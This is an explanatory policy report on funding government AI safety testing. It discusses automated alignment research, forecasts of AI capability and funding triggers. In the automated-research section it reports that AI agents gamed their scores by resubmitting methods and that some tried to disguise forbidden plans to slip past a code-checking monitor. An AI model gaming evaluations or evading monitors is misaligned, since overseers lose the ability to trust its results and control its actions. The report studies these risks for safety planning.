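Four of the ten concern honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Two concern obeying the wrong people: jailbreaks and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document). The others are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

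Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on several public tests. The agent could then try again, using what the other agents had learned. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

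The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one human idea that took the full eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training. The comparison is also unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

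The study's main limit is that every problem already had good tests, so the agents could improve a score but did not have to decide what to measure. They also worked mostly on small models and quick experiments, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that checked their code.

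*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard for people to judge. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model with more confidence than before.

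A safety programme that uses automated researchers should therefore spend some of its savings on better tests and expert review, though those savings may be small. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate, 100 government testers working 220 days a year would need $52.8 million annually, more than five times the American centre's budget. Developers pay less than list price to run their own models, so AI assistance could leave public testers further behind.

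### Ways to fund under uncertainty

Officials who do not know how fast AI will improve can still choose funding rules that limit the cost of being wrong.

| Method | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early spending | Staff, tools and research that stay useful | The danger may arrive late or not at all |
| A reserve with a trigger | Work needed only after a certain capability appears | A bad indicator can block the money |
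| Regular review | Deciding which tests to replace | Frequent reviews make it harder to hire |
| A sunset clause | Specific rules and required tests | The programme may lapse because legislators are busy |

Gan argues for spending early because early knowledge protects people for longer. That argument does not apply to test questions, which may be out of date before anyone needs them. Early money is better spent on training testers or learning how to isolate an agent safely.

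Reviews should be frequent enough to keep up with the models. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold between annual reviews but only about 2.4-fold between six-monthly ones. A department could guarantee permanent staff salaries for four years and review only the money for tests and grants. DSIT kept the power to move research money between years and programmes, so the British system already allows some of this.

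A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to look at the evidence, but Congress has often failed to pass even its ordinary budgets on time, so a good testing centre could close because of an unrelated dispute. Sunset clauses suit individual test requirements better. For example, a rule that made developers run a particular cyber test could expire after 18 months, when the test will probably no longer be useful.

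### A trigger that releases money

Suppose the Treasury had set aside £30 million for UK AISI in April 2026. The institute would receive it within 30 days if any model took control of a hardened practice network in more than half of its completed runs, without human help and with the model's safeguards off. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would confirm the result. The plan would assign £10 million in advance to harder tests and £20 million to research on defences.

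The two OpenAI models would have met this condition on 1 December, and the institute would have had the money by the new year. The router fault might have caused the money to be released a little early, so the NCSC would need the power to order a repeat test.

Suppose officials had instead promised the money when a model's 80% time horizon on the institute's cyber tasks passed 24 hours. The longest of those tasks takes 12 hours, so officials could not tell when a model had met this condition, even though it sounds more precise. If a model completed every task, they would know only that its horizon was too long to measure. The Treasury could then withhold the money for years while models kept improving, on the grounds that nobody had demonstrated a 24-hour horizon.

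A better set of tasks would not completely solve the problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size would mean releasing the money about five months early or late. The doubling time was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

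People with an interest in the result can also interfere with a funding trigger. An institute that would receive the money has a reason to build a test that models pass easily, and a developer that fears bad publicity could delay access to its model. The Treasury could guard against both by having someone else approve the pass mark and by releasing part of the money on a fixed date, whatever the tests show. If models score too high for a test to measure further progress, the Treasury should also treat that as evidence that they have passed the threshold.

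### The case that progress is slower

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known trends exaggerate what AI can do. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, he found a time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, whereas real research tasks are often ambiguous and depend on earlier work.

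OpenAI's own figures support part of this. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. However, their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% in seven months. AI can be much less capable than the benchmarks suggest and still be improving quickly.

Low reliability is also less reassuring when agents are used for attacks than for research. A company has to check all the work of an agent that fails nine times in ten, whereas a criminal might be satisfied with one success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success and, at $168 each, would cost about $3,400. Defenders might notice the failures, though, which is one reason to pay for monitoring.

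The dispute over Anthropic is harder to settle. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the company's acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot properly check either claim because, as METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that its measure covered easily checked tasks and might overstate the improvement.

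In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi took the report as a sign that AI systems might be able to drive their own improvement within a year. That is possible, but only if a very uncertain trend continues. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

A government can start spending before it decides who is right. Suppose an extra £60 million for safety would prevent £200 million of harm if progress is fast and £20 million if it is slow. Spending it all now is worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is above 22%. A more cautious plan would spend £10 million now and the rest only if fast progress becomes clear. Because most of the money would arrive late, this plan would prevent only £150 million of harm if progress is fast, and £10 million if it is slow. It would still be the better choice if the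 chance of fast progress were below 44%. Sceptics and believers could therefore agree to spend the first £10 million now and disagree only about when to spend the rest.

Premature rules are harder to correct than premature spending. Suppose a law required an expensive licence for any model whose cyber horizon was at least four times that of today's best. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would reach that threshold in just over nine months, and open-weight models could follow within another seven. The law would then cover many ordinary products, even if defences had improved enough that these models were no longer dangerous. If progress stopped before then, the law would affect nobody. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting the duty in law and letting a regulator update the threshold.

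If progress is slow, less money is wasted because tests stay useful for longer. But specialist staff and buildings are harder to justify if the danger does not arrive, particularly if the government had to outbid other public services for the staff.

### What makes sense at either pace

Basic cyber defence is worth paying for however quickly AI improves, because human attackers exploit the same weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, repair flaws within hours instead of days, keep tested backups and disconnect old systems they cannot maintain. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that the advice was not new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test did not prove that AI could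 reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Properly isolated test networks are also worth funding whether progress is fast or slow, since the incidents of 2026 happened with existing models. The same is true of reusable testing software and a permanent core of testers, who can repeat old tests on open-weight models if progress is slow and build new tests if it is fast. The case for tripling an institute's staff or setting a permanent legal threshold depends much more on the forecast.

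Developers' records of how often AI succeeds at real research tasks would help governments choose between the forecasts. OpenAI publishes some of these records and thinks the law should require every frontier developer to do so. Collecting them would cost much less than building a test like Zero Energy, and they would not become uninformative in the same way as AI improves, because researchers give more capable agents harder work.
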